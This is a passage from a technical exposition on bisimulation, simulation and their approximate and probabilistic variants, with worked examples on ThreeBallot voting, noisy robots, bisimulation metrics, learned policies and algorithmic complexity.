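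The fourth condition corrects an error in a 2017 version of the paper, where the definition lacked it and the theorem was false. The counterexample has a single agent. In one system, the agent comes twice to the same two indistinguishable states and has to choose action a on the first visit and action b on the second, which it cannot do without memory. In the other system, the second visit leads to a separate copy of the two states, which the agent can distinguish from the originals, so a memoryless strategy succeeds. The first three conditions hold between these systems, and only the fourth rules out the pairing.

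When all four conditions hold, states that are bisimilar for A satisfy the same ATL\* formulas about A. The theorem covers two readings of "can". On the subjective reading, a strategy must succeed from every state the agent considers possible, while on the objective reading it only has to succeed from the actual state. If the hidden coin shows heads, the agent can win the fair game objectively, because guessing heads would succeed, but not subjectively.

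The converse of the theorem fails on both readings. On the objective reading, once the coin has landed on heads, the agent has the same abilities whether the coin is under the cup or in plain view. But the two games are not bisimilar, because when the coin is under the cup, no single guess wins in both states the agent considers possible.

Checking this relation is also harder than checking the alternating relations for agents that see everything. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard and place it in the fifth level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger complexity classes that begins with P and NP. In practice, someone has to propose the smaller model and prove by hand that it is bisimilar to the original.

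### The ThreeBallot election

Belardinelli and colleagues did this for ThreeBallot, a voting protocol that Ronald Rivest proposed in 2006 and that uses no cryptography. Each voter fills in three ballots, marking the chosen candidate on two of them and every other candidate on one. The voter casts all three separately and takes home a copy of one. The officials publish all the ballots, count the marks for each candidate and subtract the number of voters from each count.

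The main property, a form of coercion resistance, is that an attacker who is also a voter has no strategy for finding out how another person voted once the ballots are public. The published formula should join "the ballots are public and the person has voted" to "the attacker knows the vote" with "and". It uses "if … then", which makes the attacker's goal trivially true before publication. Anonymity was also checked, meaning that the attacker never knows how the other person voted.

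They built three models:

- The full model includes every way of filling in the three ballots and copies the ballots to a public board in random order. With two candidates, there are nine ways to vote for a given one.
- The sorted model keeps only one order for each set of three ballots, which reduces the nine ways to two.
- The totals model also replaces the public board with a running count of marks for each candidate.

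All three are bisimilar for the attacker if the recorded facts include only how people voted. Belardinelli and colleagues ran the model checker MCMAS with a limit of two hours. These are the numbers of reachable states and the times for anonymity:

| Voters, candidates | Full model | Sorted model | Totals model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 5.9 million, 1.1 s | 290,000, 0.9 s | 6,300, 0.1 s |
| 2, 4 | 8.8 billion, 3,200 s | no result | 4.6 million, 1.6 s |
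| 3, 3 | 24 trillion, 6,456 s | 150 billion, 7,101 s | 6.2 million, 4.1 s |
| 4, 2 | 170 trillion, 440 s | 400 billion, 323 s | 7.8 million, 1.3 s |

The sorted model has far fewer states than the full one but is sometimes slower to check. Like NuSMV, MCMAS uses decision diagrams, and Belardinelli and colleagues suspect that the restrictions on the ballots make these diagrams larger.

For coercion resistance with uniform strategies, MCMAS could handle the full model only with two voters, taking 3,714 seconds when there were four candidates. With three or four voters, it crashed or ran out of time. On the totals model, it handled nine voters and two candidates in 140 seconds. Its options for uniform strategies were also unstable, and some runs gave inconsistent results. The checks on the larger full and sorted models therefore let the attacker see the whole state. If that attacker has no successful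 strategy, neither does one who sees less.

None of the models includes the copy that a voter takes home, so the results do not cover a coercer who demands this copy and compares it with the published ballots. The bisimulation also preserves only the attacker's abilities, whereas full coercion resistance requires that voters can vote as they wish while appearing to obey. Proving that would need a bisimulation for the voter.

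## Noisy robots and approximate versions of both relations

In the games above, the environment could choose any outcome. Often we also know how likely each outcome is, for example that a gripper misses about half the time. Once a model includes these probabilities, two systems match only if their probabilities are equal, which is almost never true of two real machines.

### Two grippers that are almost the same

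Suppose that an action leads from a state to several next states, each with a fixed probability. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou adapted bisimulation to such systems in 1991. A probabilistic bisimulation is an equivalence relation R on the states, so it sorts them into classes. Every pair (s, t) in R meets two conditions:

1. The two states agree on the facts.
2. For every action a and every class C, the probability that a leads from s into C equals the probability that a leads from t into C.

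To compare two systems, we combine their states into one set. The second condition adds up probabilities over a class because the states in a class behave alike. A robot that ends up holding the parcel in its left hand or its right hand, each with probability 0.25, can therefore be bisimilar to a one-handed robot that succeeds with probability 0.5.

Suppose one robot grips a parcel with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51. The fact "holding" is true after a success and false after a miss, so no bisimulation puts the two results in the same class. The class that contains the successes gets probability 0.50 from one robot and 0.51 from the other, so the robots are not bisimilar. They would be bisimilar if we ignored the probabilities, since each can succeed and each can miss.

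The probabilistic logic PCTL\* replaces the quantifiers A and E of CTL\* with probability thresholds, and bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL\* formulas. The formula "with probability at least 0.505, the next state is a holding state" is true only of the second robot.

Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that an arbitrarily small change in one probability can make two bisimilar states non-bisimilar, which makes the quotient larger. If an engineer measures the success rates of fifty robots of the same type, the estimates will differ slightly, so a model that could have used one state for all the robots will need fifty states.

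### A robot with a noisy sonar

One way to avoid the problem is to find a high-level description that leaves out the noise. Hofmann and Belle (2023), in *Abstracting Noisy Robot Programs*, extended m-bisimulation, the relation from the delivery example, to do this. Their robot starts three units from a wall. When it tries to move one unit, it does so with probability 0.6, stays put with probability 0.2, and moves two units with probability 0.2. It cannot directly detect how far it has moved. Its sonar gives the correct distance with probability 0.8 and is one unit too high or too low with probability 0.1 each.

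The high-level theory has no noise. The robot is near the wall (at most 2 units away), in the middle (more than 2 and at most 5) or far away (more than 5), and the actions goto(near) and goto(far) always work. The refinement mapping turns goto(near) into a loop. The robot uses its sonar, and until it is certain that the distance is at most 2, it moves one unit towards the wall and uses the sonar again.

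The robot knows that it starts at 3. After one move towards the wall, it is at 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The next reading changes these beliefs:

| Reading | Probability of this reading | Belief in 1, 2 and 3 | Certain of being near? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1, 0, 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.04, 0.92, 0.04 | no |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0, 0.27, 0.73 | no |
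| 4 | 0.02 | 0, 0, 1 | no |

For example, a sonar reading of 2 has weight 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if the robot is at 1, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if it is at 2 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if it is at 3. Dividing by the total of 0.52 gives the beliefs in the table. These numbers follow the axioms, while the diagram in the paper leaves out the chance of moving too far and so gives slightly different beliefs. For the effect of the sonar, we follow Hofmann's thesis, *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), because an axiom in the conference paper makes the robot's location equal to whatever the sonar reads, so a wrong reading would move the robot.

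### Equal degrees of belief

Hofmann and Belle keep the conditions of m-bisimulation on facts and actions and add three about belief:

1. Equal belief: the robot's degree of belief in the low-level counterparts of a high-level situation equals the high-level agent's degree of belief in that situation.
2. Matching possibilities: every situation that one agent considers possible has a counterpart that the other considers possible, in both directions.
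3. Definiteness: no low-level situation has two high-level partners.

The equal-belief condition has to hold separately for everything the robot may have observed. In one of their examples, the high-level agent considers two situations possible, with weights 1 and 3, so it believes in the first to degree 1/4. The low-level counterparts of the first situation fall into two groups according to what the robot has observed. One group has weight 0.7 out of 2.8 and the other 0.5 out of 2.0, so the degree of belief is 1/4 in both cases and the condition holds.

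Without definiteness, the comparison of beliefs would go wrong, because if one low-level situation had two high-level partners, both partners would count towards the high-level total while the low-level situation would count only once.

The noisy robot meets the condition because its loop ends only when it is certain. After a reading of 1, it considers only distances 1 and 2 possible. Both are near, so its belief in "near" is 1, as in the high-level theory. Hofmann and Belle prove that the high-level theory is a sound and complete abstraction of the noisy one.

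As a result, the two theories imply the same high-level statements about what is true, and what the agent believes, after a program finishes. A planner can work with goto(near) and goto(far) and ignore probabilities. In the sample run, one goto(near) stands for seven low-level actions (four readings and three moves). Switching to a sonar with different error rates changes only the low-level theory, but someone has to prove again that the abstraction is sound.

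The guarantee excludes statements with "always" and covers only runs that finish. As Banihashemi and colleagues note, the logic cannot express that the agent has a strategy that is certain to finish whatever the sensors and motors do. This robot's loop ends with probability 1, because each move brings it one unit closer on average, but proving this takes a separate argument.

The high-level theory also leaves out what happens inside the loop, so the planner treats goto(near) as an action that always works. Suppose the first reading after the move is 2. The robot is 96% sure that it is near, but it has to be certain, so it moves again. The axioms do not make the wall stop the robot, and with a probability of about 0.22 this move takes it to distance 0 or beyond.

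### Why equal belief may be too strict

A sensible designer might let the robot stop when it is 95% sure. It would then stop after a reading of 2 and avoid the risky extra move. But its belief in "near" would be 0.96 after a reading of 2 and 1 after a reading of 1, while the high-level theory has 1 for both, so the equal-belief condition fails. No single number could match both beliefs, so the designer would have to add the two kinds of ending to the high-level theory, which would bring back some of the noise.

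Banihashemi and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, saying that exact equality of beliefs may be too strict for some applications. They also describe a weaker option from Belle's earlier framework for models without actions. It requires only that a high-level statement with non-zero probability at the low level also has non-zero probability at the high level. The robot that stops at 95% fails even this test, because "in the middle" has probability 0.04 at the low level and 0 in the noise-free theory.

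### An allowed error at every step

For systems without beliefs, a simple remedy is to allow a small error e in each step. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, use the following definition for Markov chains, which are probabilistic systems in which nobody makes choices. A symmetric relation R is an e-bisimulation if every pair (s, t) in R meets two conditions:

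1. The two states agree on the facts.
2. For every set T of states, the probability of moving from t to a state related to some member of T is at least the probability of moving from s into T, minus e.

With e = 0, this is ordinary probabilistic bisimulation for systems with countably many states. The two grippers are e-bisimilar for e = 0.01.

Bian and Abate prove that if two states are e-bisimilar, the probabilities of any property of the first k steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)^k. This is because we can run both systems side by side and choose their random outcomes together, which lets us keep them in related states with probability at least 1 − e in each step. They are then still related after k steps with probability at least (1 − e)^k, and as long as they are related, the same facts hold in both.

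| Steps k | Largest difference, e = 0.01 | Largest difference, e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.632 |

So with an error of one percent per step, the formula guarantees very little about a property of 100 steps. No tighter formula holds for all systems, because some reach the bound it gives. If one robot never drops its parcel and another drops it with probability 0.01 in each step, "no drop in 100 steps" has probability 1 for the first and 0.366 for the second.

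The bound is far too pessimistic for other pairs. If the two grippers try 100 times each, and the first succeeds about 50 times and the second about 51, the probability of any property of the 100 results differs by at most about 0.08. Bian and Abate explain this difference in terms of an observer who sees one run of a system chosen by a fair coin toss. The best observer guesses the system correctly with probability one half plus half the difference, which is 0.54 for the grippers and 0.82 for the two carrying robots.

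The theorem does not cover properties without a time limit. "The robot never drops the parcel" has probability 1 for one carrying robot and 0 for the other, however small the second robot's error is, as long as it is not zero. Bian and Abate also assume that no agent makes choices. If one does, the condition has to hold for each of its actions.

Some researchers word the second condition differently, requiring only that the two probabilities of moving into T differ by at most e for sets T that contain every state related to any of their members. Bian and Abate show that the error can then reach 1 after two steps. For example, suppose there are 101 states from which the next step succeeds with probability 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and each state is related to its neighbours. Any set T that contains one of these states must contain all of them, so a robot that always moves to the first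 state and a robot that always moves to the last pass the test, even though one always fails and the other always succeeds.

An allowed error also makes merging states harder. With e = 0.01, a gripper with success rate 0.51 is related to one with 0.50 and to one with 0.52, but the last two are not related to each other. There are no classes to merge. Spork and colleagues compare eight approximate relations and find that they fall into two groups:

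- In some, errors add up in the natural way: if s is within 0.01 of t, and t within 0.01 of u, then s is within 0.02 of u. These relations do not give a quotient.
- The others are equivalence relations by definition, so merging works. But their errors need not add up in this way, and they can even separate two systems that are exactly bisimilar.

Under one relation of the second type, two systems are equivalent if small changes to their probabilities would make them exactly bisimilar. The grippers are equivalent in this sense because setting both success rates to 0.505 would make them exactly bisimilar.

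### Bisimulation metrics

Another approach replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup defined such a distance in 2004 for Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses actions, outcomes are random and each action earns a reward. Let r(s, a) be the average reward for action a in state s, and let γ be a discount factor below 1, by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. The bisimulation metric d is the smallest solution of

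d(s, t) = max over actions a of ( |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(s, t, a) ).

To compute W, we match the possible next states after a in s with those after a in t, using each state exactly as much as its probability allows. W is the smallest average distance between matched states that any matching achieves.

The distance is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar, if bisimilarity compares rewards instead of facts. It also limits how much the states' values can differ, where a state's value is the best total reward achievable from it: |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t). The proof is by induction. If the inequality holds for the next states, then after any action the expected future rewards differ by at most W, and the immediate rewards differ by at most the first term.

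If each successful grip earns 1 and γ = 0.99, the grippers earn 0.50 and 0.51 per attempt on average, and their values are 50 and 51. Both robots try again after each attempt, so d = 0.01 + 0.99d, which gives d = 1. This equals the difference in their values, so the bound is exact here. A difference of 1 out of a possible 100 is small, although the same robots had an error bound of 0.63 over 100 steps. The results differ because a value adds up many small contributions, while a property such as "no drop" can depend on a single slip.

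The metric is also large when one slip has lasting consequences. If the two carrying robots earn 1 per step until they drop the parcel and nothing afterwards, their values are 100 and about 50, so their distance is about 50.

The bound assumes a discount factor below 1. The metric depends on the rewards, so if one robot scratches the floor, the other does not, and the reward ignores scratches, their distance can be 0. The bound applies to the best value in each state, but not to the value of a fixed policy, which may choose different actions in two states that are close together. Other versions of the metric handle a single policy, or use properties instead of rewards. Bian and Abate mention a version without discounting that loosely bounds the difference between the probabilities of infinite runs.

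### One-way simulation and a lower bound on success

If an engineer only wants to know that a robot succeeds often enough, a relation in one direction is sufficient. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) use one in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* for robots whose equations of motion are unknown. Their program works only from samples, each recording a state, a control input and the state that followed.

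They divide the continuous state space into a grid, and each cell becomes one abstract state. For an abstract action, the abstract model contains a range of probabilities for the next cell instead of a single number. A relation between real states and cells is a probabilistic simulation if it meets three conditions:

1. Every real initial state has a related abstract initial state.
2. An abstract state has a fact only if the fact holds in all the real states related to it, and the negation of a fact only if it fails in all of them.
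3. For every abstract action, the robot has a control input whose real outcome probabilities lie within the abstract range, with real and abstract outcomes related.

As in alternating simulation, the robot can carry out every abstract action, and the abstract environment can do everything that the real one does. If a controller reaches the goal with probability 0.8 in the abstract model even when the environment always picks the worst probabilities in its range, then the corresponding controller reaches it with probability at least 0.8 in reality.

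The result is only a lower bound. The worst case in the abstract model may never occur, so a robot with a bound of 0.5 may still succeed 95% of the time. Exact bisimulation would give the same probability in both systems. The bound does not have to be reduced by 1 − (1 − e)^k over k steps, because the ranges already include the uncertainty of each step.

To find the ranges, the program needs a known limit on how strongly the next state can depend on the current state and input. For each sample, it computes a box that must contain the next states of all the points in the same cell under the same noise. It counts the boxes that lie entirely inside a target interval and those that touch it. If 300 of 1,000 boxes lie inside and 450 touch it, the probability of landing in the interval is roughly between 0.30 and 0.45. The program widens this range to allow for sampling error.

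The abstraction is "factored" because the program estimates the probabilities separately for each coordinate, such as position and velocity. This requires the noise in different coordinates to be independent. With n coordinates and κ intervals for each, the factored tables are smaller than the full ones by a factor of κ^(n−1)/n. The samples must also be independent, and the controller must observe the state exactly, which the robot with the sonar cannot do. Under these assumptions, the simulation relation exists with a probability of at least 1 − β, where the engineer chooses β. When it does, the lower bound holds for every controller at once, including one that an algorithm has optimised on the same data.

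Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems with a confidence of 95% and compared it with their earlier "flat" method, which does not separate the coordinates. These are the lower bounds on the probability of success:

| System | Flat, 1,000 samples | Factored, 1,000 samples | Flat, 25,000 samples | Factored, 25,000 samples | Memory, flat and factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
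| Point mass on a line | 90.1% | 91.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 32 MB, 11 MB |
| Pendulum swing-up | 35.0% | 49.4% | 89.3% | 90.8% | 162 MB, 35 MB |
| Car in a valley | 7.4% | 9.4% | 88.8% | 90.2% | 369 MB, 140 MB |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 0.1% | 26.8% | 86.1% | 92.2% | 6.2 GB, 0.4 GB |
| Robot on a plane | out of memory | 50.2% | out of memory | 86.8% | 80 GB, 3.4 GB |

Sample counts are per cell-action pair. The systems are the same in every column, so a bound such as 0.1% for the unicycle reflects a shortage of data, not a bad robot. Factoring helps most when there are few samples and many coordinates. For the robot on a plane, the tables should be 6,750 times smaller by the formula, but the measured saving was about 24-fold because both programs use sparse storage.

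The amount of data the method needs is the main obstacle to using it on physical machines. The plane robot has 810,000 cells and nine control inputs, so 25,000 samples for each cell-input pair come to about 182 billion observations, which a simulator can supply but a real robot cannot.

Some properties also cannot be guaranteed with any finite amount of data. If a transition never appears in the data, the program still has to allow a small probability for it. In the worst case, the robot may therefore leave the safe area at any step, so the lower bound on the probability of staying inside forever is 0.

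### Checking a learned policy

A neural network policy learned by trial and error is hard to verify directly. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) learn a small discrete model of the environment, called the latent model, and a simpler policy that imitates the original one. To run the simpler policy in the real environment, the agent uses one learned function to map the real state to a latent state, chooses a latent action, and uses another learned function to turn that action into a real one. The latent model is small enough for a model checker, which can compute, for example, how likely the simpler policy is to fail within a given time.

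The answer is useful only if the latent model resembles the environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez measure the resemblance with two "local losses". The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the latent one. The transition loss L_P is the average distance between the distribution of the real next state, translated into latent states, and the distribution the latent model predicts. As in the bisimulation metric, the distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over all ways of matching them. If both losses are 0, every state the policy regularly visits is bisimilar to its latent state under this policy.

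Otherwise the losses limit the average error in the policy's value. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that different latent states have distance 1. In each step, the reward contributes an error of L_R on average. With probability L_P, the two systems also end up in different latent states, which can cost up to 1/(1 − γ) in later rewards. Adding up the discounted steps gives a bound of

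(L_R + γL_P/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, L_R = 0 and L_P = 0.01, the bound is 99, while no policy can earn more than 100. Lowering the bound to 1 requires a transition loss of about 0.0001. As with the error per step, the guarantee over a long run may be weak even for a model that seems accurate over one step.

Both losses are averages over the states the simpler policy visits in the long run, so they do not cover the original neural network, whose choices can differ from the simpler policy's, or any policy that visits other states. Even for the simpler policy, an average can hide a large error in a rare state. If the transition loss is 0.001, the latent model may be completely wrong about a state the agent visits once in a thousand steps, and a state just before an accident could easily be that rare.

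## What it costs to check each relation

When we can list all the states and moves of a system, an algorithm can decide whether two states are bisimilar, or whether one simulates the other. Bisimilarity is faster to decide, although it is the stronger relation. However, a relation that merges few states leaves a large model to check afterwards. If a system is too large to list, someone has to prove that the relation holds.

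### Partition refinement

One way to find the largest bisimulation, which we used for the careful and the plain robot, is to remove unmatched pairs of states. With n states, this can mean storing n² pairs. Bisimilarity is an equivalence relation, so a program can sort the states into blocks instead. This method, partition refinement, has three steps:

1. Put states with the same facts into the same block.
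2. Look for an action a and blocks B and C such that some states in B have an a-move into C and others do not. Split B into these two groups.
3. Repeat step 2 until no such split exists.

Two states are bisimilar exactly when they end up in the same block. The method never separates bisimilar states, because if one of them has a move into C, the other has a matching move to a bisimilar state, which is still in C. When no split remains, states in the same block can match each other's moves, so being in the same block is a bisimulation.

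We can run the method on robots P and Q, which have nine states in total. They simulate each other, even though Q sometimes grips the parcel askew and ends up in Blocked. The bays never split, so we leave them out of the table.

| Step | Reason for the split | Shelf states | States that hold the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | {P's Shelf, Q's Shelf} | {P's Holding, Q's Holding, Blocked} |
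| 1 | Blocked has no move to the right bay | {P's Shelf, Q's Shelf} | {P's Holding, Q's Holding}, {Blocked} |
| 2 | only Q can pick up into Blocked | {P's Shelf}, {Q's Shelf} | {P's Holding, Q's Holding}, {Blocked} |

The result has six blocks, and the two starting states are in different ones, so the robots are not bisimilar. The splits follow the challenger's winning strategy backwards, starting with the missing move to the right bay and then the pick-up that leads there.

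The running time depends on how the program looks for splits. Suppose a traffic light stays green for 1,000 steps while a counter runs from 999 down to 0, then turns yellow, red and green again. The facts record the colour but not the counter. The program first splits off the green state with counter 0, because only that state leads to yellow, then the one with counter 1, and so on, for 999 splits. If it scanned all 1,002 moves after every split, it would check about a million in total.

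Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan published a faster method in 1987. When the program splits a block that it has already used to split others, it scans only the moves into the smaller part. It has stored how many moves each state has into the old block, so it can find the number into the larger part by subtraction. Each time the program scans the moves into a given state, the part containing that state is at most half as large as it was the previous time. With n states and m moves, the program therefore scans each move at most about log₂ n times, and its running time is proportional to m log n.

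### Why simulation takes longer

Simulation is not symmetric, so blocks cannot represent it. For example, Q's Holding simulates Blocked, but not vice versa. For each state, algorithms for simulation therefore keep a set of states that may simulate it, and remove members until nothing changes. They take time proportional to nm, or at best to m times the number of classes of states that simulate each other, which can be as high as n.

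For a system with a million states (n) and ten million moves (m), m log n is about 200 million and nm is ten trillion. At 100 million steps per second, m log n steps take about two seconds and nm steps take about 28 hours.

Groote and Martens (2024), in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Simulation*, showed that a much faster algorithm for simulation is unlikely to exist. Their proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about testing whether a logical formula made of clauses joined by "and" is satisfiable. If it is true, no algorithm can do this for every formula with v variables in time 2^(δv) for any δ below 1, so trying all 2^v assignments is essentially the best method.

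The proof turns a formula into two deterministic automata. Both read an assignment of truth values followed by one bit for each clause. A 0 means that a variable in the first half of the assignment makes the clause true, and a 1 means that a variable in the second half does. The first automaton checks the clauses marked 0, and the second checks those marked 1.

In the formula (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), x is in the first half of the variables and y is in the second. If both variables are true, both automata accept the input 01, because x makes the first clause true and y makes the second true. If x is true and y is false, the second clause is false, so no input works for that assignment. In general, both automata accept some common input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

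Each automaton stores only half of the assignment, so it has roughly N = 2^(v/2) states. The two automata accept no common input exactly when the second rejects every input that the first accepts. For deterministic systems, this inclusion is the same as simulation, provided that an extra action marks acceptance. A simulation test running in time N^(2−ε) would therefore decide the formula in about 2^(v(1−ε/2)) steps, which contradicts the hypothesis.

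Checking mutual simulation is as hard as checking simulation if there is a single nondeterministic choice. Let t be a new state whose only move is an a-move to the start of system B, and let s have a-moves to the starts of both A and B. Then s always simulates t, and t simulates s exactly when B simulates A. If both systems are deterministic, mutual simulation is the same as bisimilarity, which an almost linear algorithm can decide.

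Kučera and Mayr, in *Why is Simulation Harder Than Bisimulation?*, gave a more general explanation in 2002, which also covers many kinds of infinite system. They translate questions about bisimilarity into questions about simulation by adding states and actions that let the simulation game imitate the bisimulation game. In the simulation game the challenger may move only one of the two tokens, but the added actions let the challenger announce a move of the other one. Suppose the challenger holds P's token and wants Q to pick up into Blocked:

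1. The challenger plays a new action that stands for "Q picks up into Blocked". P's token stays where it is.
2. The defender moves Q's token to a new state that records this announcement and P's answer, "P picks up into Holding".
3. The challenger plays a new action that stands for "carry out this answer". P's token goes to Holding and Q's token to Blocked.

If the challenger plays anything else in step 3, the defender can win by moving to a state that can copy every action forever. Otherwise the tokens are where one round of the bisimulation game would have left them. The challenger can now go right with P and win.

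The added parts make the systems only polynomially larger, so an efficient test for simulation gives an efficient test for bisimilarity wherever the construction works. This explains why simulation is never much easier to check than bisimilarity in these cases. Kučera and Mayr can also translate mutual simulation into bisimilarity efficiently for finite systems, but they doubt that any efficient translation works in general. The gap between m log n and nm on finite systems depends instead on Groote and Martens's bound.

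Comparing traces is much harder than checking simulation or bisimulation. After a given trace, a nondeterministic system may be in any of several states, so an algorithm must track sets of states, and n states have 2ⁿ subsets. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory.

| Question about two finite systems | Nondeterministic | Deterministic, fixed set of actions |
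|---|---|---|
| Are they bisimilar? | about m log n | almost linear |
| Does one simulate the other? | about nm | about n² |
| Do they simulate each other? | about nm | almost linear |
| Does one have all the traces of the other? | PSPACE-complete | about n² |

### Simulation as a quick test for trace inclusion

Since simulation implies trace inclusion, a program checking for trace inclusion can try the faster simulation test first. Masopust (2026), in *Deciding Relabeling Observation Consistency in Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems*, does this for plants with groups of identical machines. A designer can build one controller for a template machine instead of a new one whenever the number of machines changes. But the template merges events of different machines, so the controller may forbid more than necessary.

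One condition for avoiding this concerns an observer who sees only some of the events. If a template run looks to that observer like a run of the real plant, the plant must have a run that corresponds to the template run and produces the same observation. Masopust proves that this condition amounts to a trace inclusion between two automata, and that deciding it is PSPACE-complete. If the plant has n states, the inclusion holds when an automaton with n states has every trace of one with about n² states.

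The quick test checks in polynomial time whether the smaller automaton simulates the larger one. If it does, the condition holds, but the condition may also hold when it does not. In one of Masopust's examples, simulation fails because the larger automaton can continue with either of two events after the first step, while the smaller one has to be in a state that allows only one of them. The faulty drinks machine fails to simulate the original for the same reason, although it has the same traces.

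### Why bisimulation leaves larger models

Engineers usually compute these relations to get a smaller system to analyse, and bisimulation can leave more states than simulation does. No two states of the countdown light are bisimilar, so its bisimulation quotient still has 1,002 states. If the smaller system only has to simulate the light, we can merge the 1,000 green states into one that can either stay green or turn yellow. The resulting three-state system is enough to prove that green never changes straight to red.

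Mutual simulation can also reduce the number of states. No two states of robot Q are bisimilar, so the bisimulation quotient keeps all five. But Holding can do everything that Blocked can, so we can delete the pick-up that leads to Blocked. This leaves P, which has four states and satisfies the same ACTL\* and ECTL\* formulas as Q.

How much work a one-way abstraction saves depends on the property. The three-state light can stay green forever, so the property "yellow always comes again" gives a false alarm. Counterexample-guided refinement separates the green state with counter 0 from the others, gets another false alarm, separates the state with counter 1, and so on. After 999 refinements it has rebuilt the whole system. The bisimulation quotient may be large, but a program can compute it without knowing the property, and checking the quotient gives the right answer for every CTL\* property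 of the recorded facts.

### When minimising first saves time

Computing the quotient may take more time than it saves, even if the quotient is small. *Bisimulation Minimization and Symbolic Model Checking* (Fisler and Vardi, 2002) compared minimising a system with directly checking its invariants, which are properties that must hold in every reachable state. *Bisimulation minimisation mostly speeds up probabilistic model checking* (Katoen, Kemna and colleagues, 2007) summarises the results of this line of work. Minimisation drastically reduced the number of states, in some cases to about the logarithm of the original number, but minimising and then checking the quotient took significantly longer than checking the original system.

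For example, suppose the countdown light also has a state "dark" to which no move leads, and we want to prove that the light never goes dark. A model checker can work backwards from "dark", find that no state leads there, and stop. Partition refinement would first make 999 irrelevant splits.

A direct check can also stop at the first violation, whereas minimisation typically needs the entire reachable state space, which Dehnert, Katoen and Parker call its main drawback. In tools that store sets of states as decision diagrams, the diagrams also mostly grow when minimisation shrinks the system.

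Katoen and colleagues found the opposite for probabilistic systems, where a model checker computes the probability of an event. They built minimisation into the model checker MRMC and tried it on standard examples. One was Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it through random members of a group. The property checked was a limit on the probability that dishonest members identify the sender. Another was a leader election protocol, in which computers in a ring draw random identities until at least one is unique. Here the property concerned the probability of electing a leader within a fixed number of steps.

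| Example | States | Direct check | States in quotient | Minimising | Checking the quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds, 5 honest members | 18,817 | 139 ms | 209 | 14 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Crowds, 10 honest members | 352,535 | 2,640 ms | 221 | 400 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Crowds, 15 honest members | 2,464,168 | 20,600 ms | 221 | 4,180 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Leader election, 4 computers, 8 identities | 12,302 | 7 ms | 10 | 9 ms | 0.01 ms |
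| Leader election, 4 computers, 16 identities | 196,622 | 165 ms | 10 | 175 ms | 0.01 ms |

For the largest Crowds model, the quotient has 11,150 times fewer states, but the total time falls only by a factor of 4.9, because minimising takes almost all of the remaining time. The advantage grows with the number of properties to check. Each further property takes a few milliseconds instead of 20 seconds, as long as the quotient keeps the facts that the property mentions.

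The difference from Fisler and Vardi's results comes from how long the direct check takes. To compute a probability, the program goes over all the moves repeatedly, while probabilistic minimisation is only slightly slower than ordinary minimisation. In the leader election example with four computers, the limit is 15 steps, so the direct check needs only about 15 passes and minimisation saves no time.

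Katoen and colleagues also made the relation depend on the property. To find the probability of reaching a goal, the program can merge all states that are certain to reach it into one group, and all states that cannot reach it into another, before it starts splitting. The relation ignores other facts about the states, so the quotient can be smaller, but it is valid only for formulas built from the same parts. If the property has a step limit, the program cannot merge states just because they are certain to reach the goal eventually, since they may need different numbers of steps.

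### Finding an abstraction for an agent theory

Partition refinement does not apply directly to most agent theories, because their models have infinitely many situations. Bounded theories are an exception, since an algorithm can build a finite bisimilar system from their axioms. For other theories, Banihashemi and colleagues' conditions let a designer test an existing high-level theory, and Cui, Kuang and Liu's Z3 checker automates such a test for one class of abstractions. But a designer who has only the detailed theory and a refinement mapping may want to know whether any high-level theory fits them.

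In *Agent Abstraction via Forgetting in the Situation Calculus* (2020), Luo, Liu and colleagues proved that a sound and complete abstraction exists if and only if all refinements of the same high-level sequence agree on the high-level fluents and on which high-level actions can follow. The toll road example shows why this agreement is necessary. A designer can sometimes ensure it by adding a test. For example, the program "move any number of blocks to the table" can make the fluent "all blocks are on the table" true or leave it false. If the program ends with a test that all blocks are on the table, every complete run has the same high-level effect.

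The abstraction may still not be a standard action theory, in which the current fluents determine what the agent can do. Suppose block B₁ is on the table, and the theory leaves open whether B₂ is on the table or on B₁. The only high-level fluent is "some block is on the table", and the only high-level action moves a block to the table. The fluent is true in both cases, but the agent can move B₂ to the table only if it is on B₁, so no precondition that mentions only this fluent is correct.

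If the fluents do determine what can happen, Luo and colleagues can compute the high-level theory by "forgetting" the low-level vocabulary. Forgetting a symbol removes everything a theory implies about it and keeps all other consequences. For example, if we forget whether block B is on the table, the statement "every block is on the table" becomes "every block except possibly B is on the table". To get the precondition of a high-level action, the method takes three steps:

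1. Describe all the low-level situations that the agent can reach by refining high-level actions.
2. Describe the situations in which the program for the action can run.
3. Combine the two descriptions with the refinement mapping and forget all the low-level fluents.

The result may be a second-order formula, which quantifies over relations as well as objects and is much harder to reason with. The calculation may never end if a program contains a loop, and describing the reachable situations involves a loop even if no program does. Luo and colleagues prove that the method always succeeds for propositional theories, which have finitely many yes-or-no facts and no variables for objects. They assume that each basic action has one outcome.

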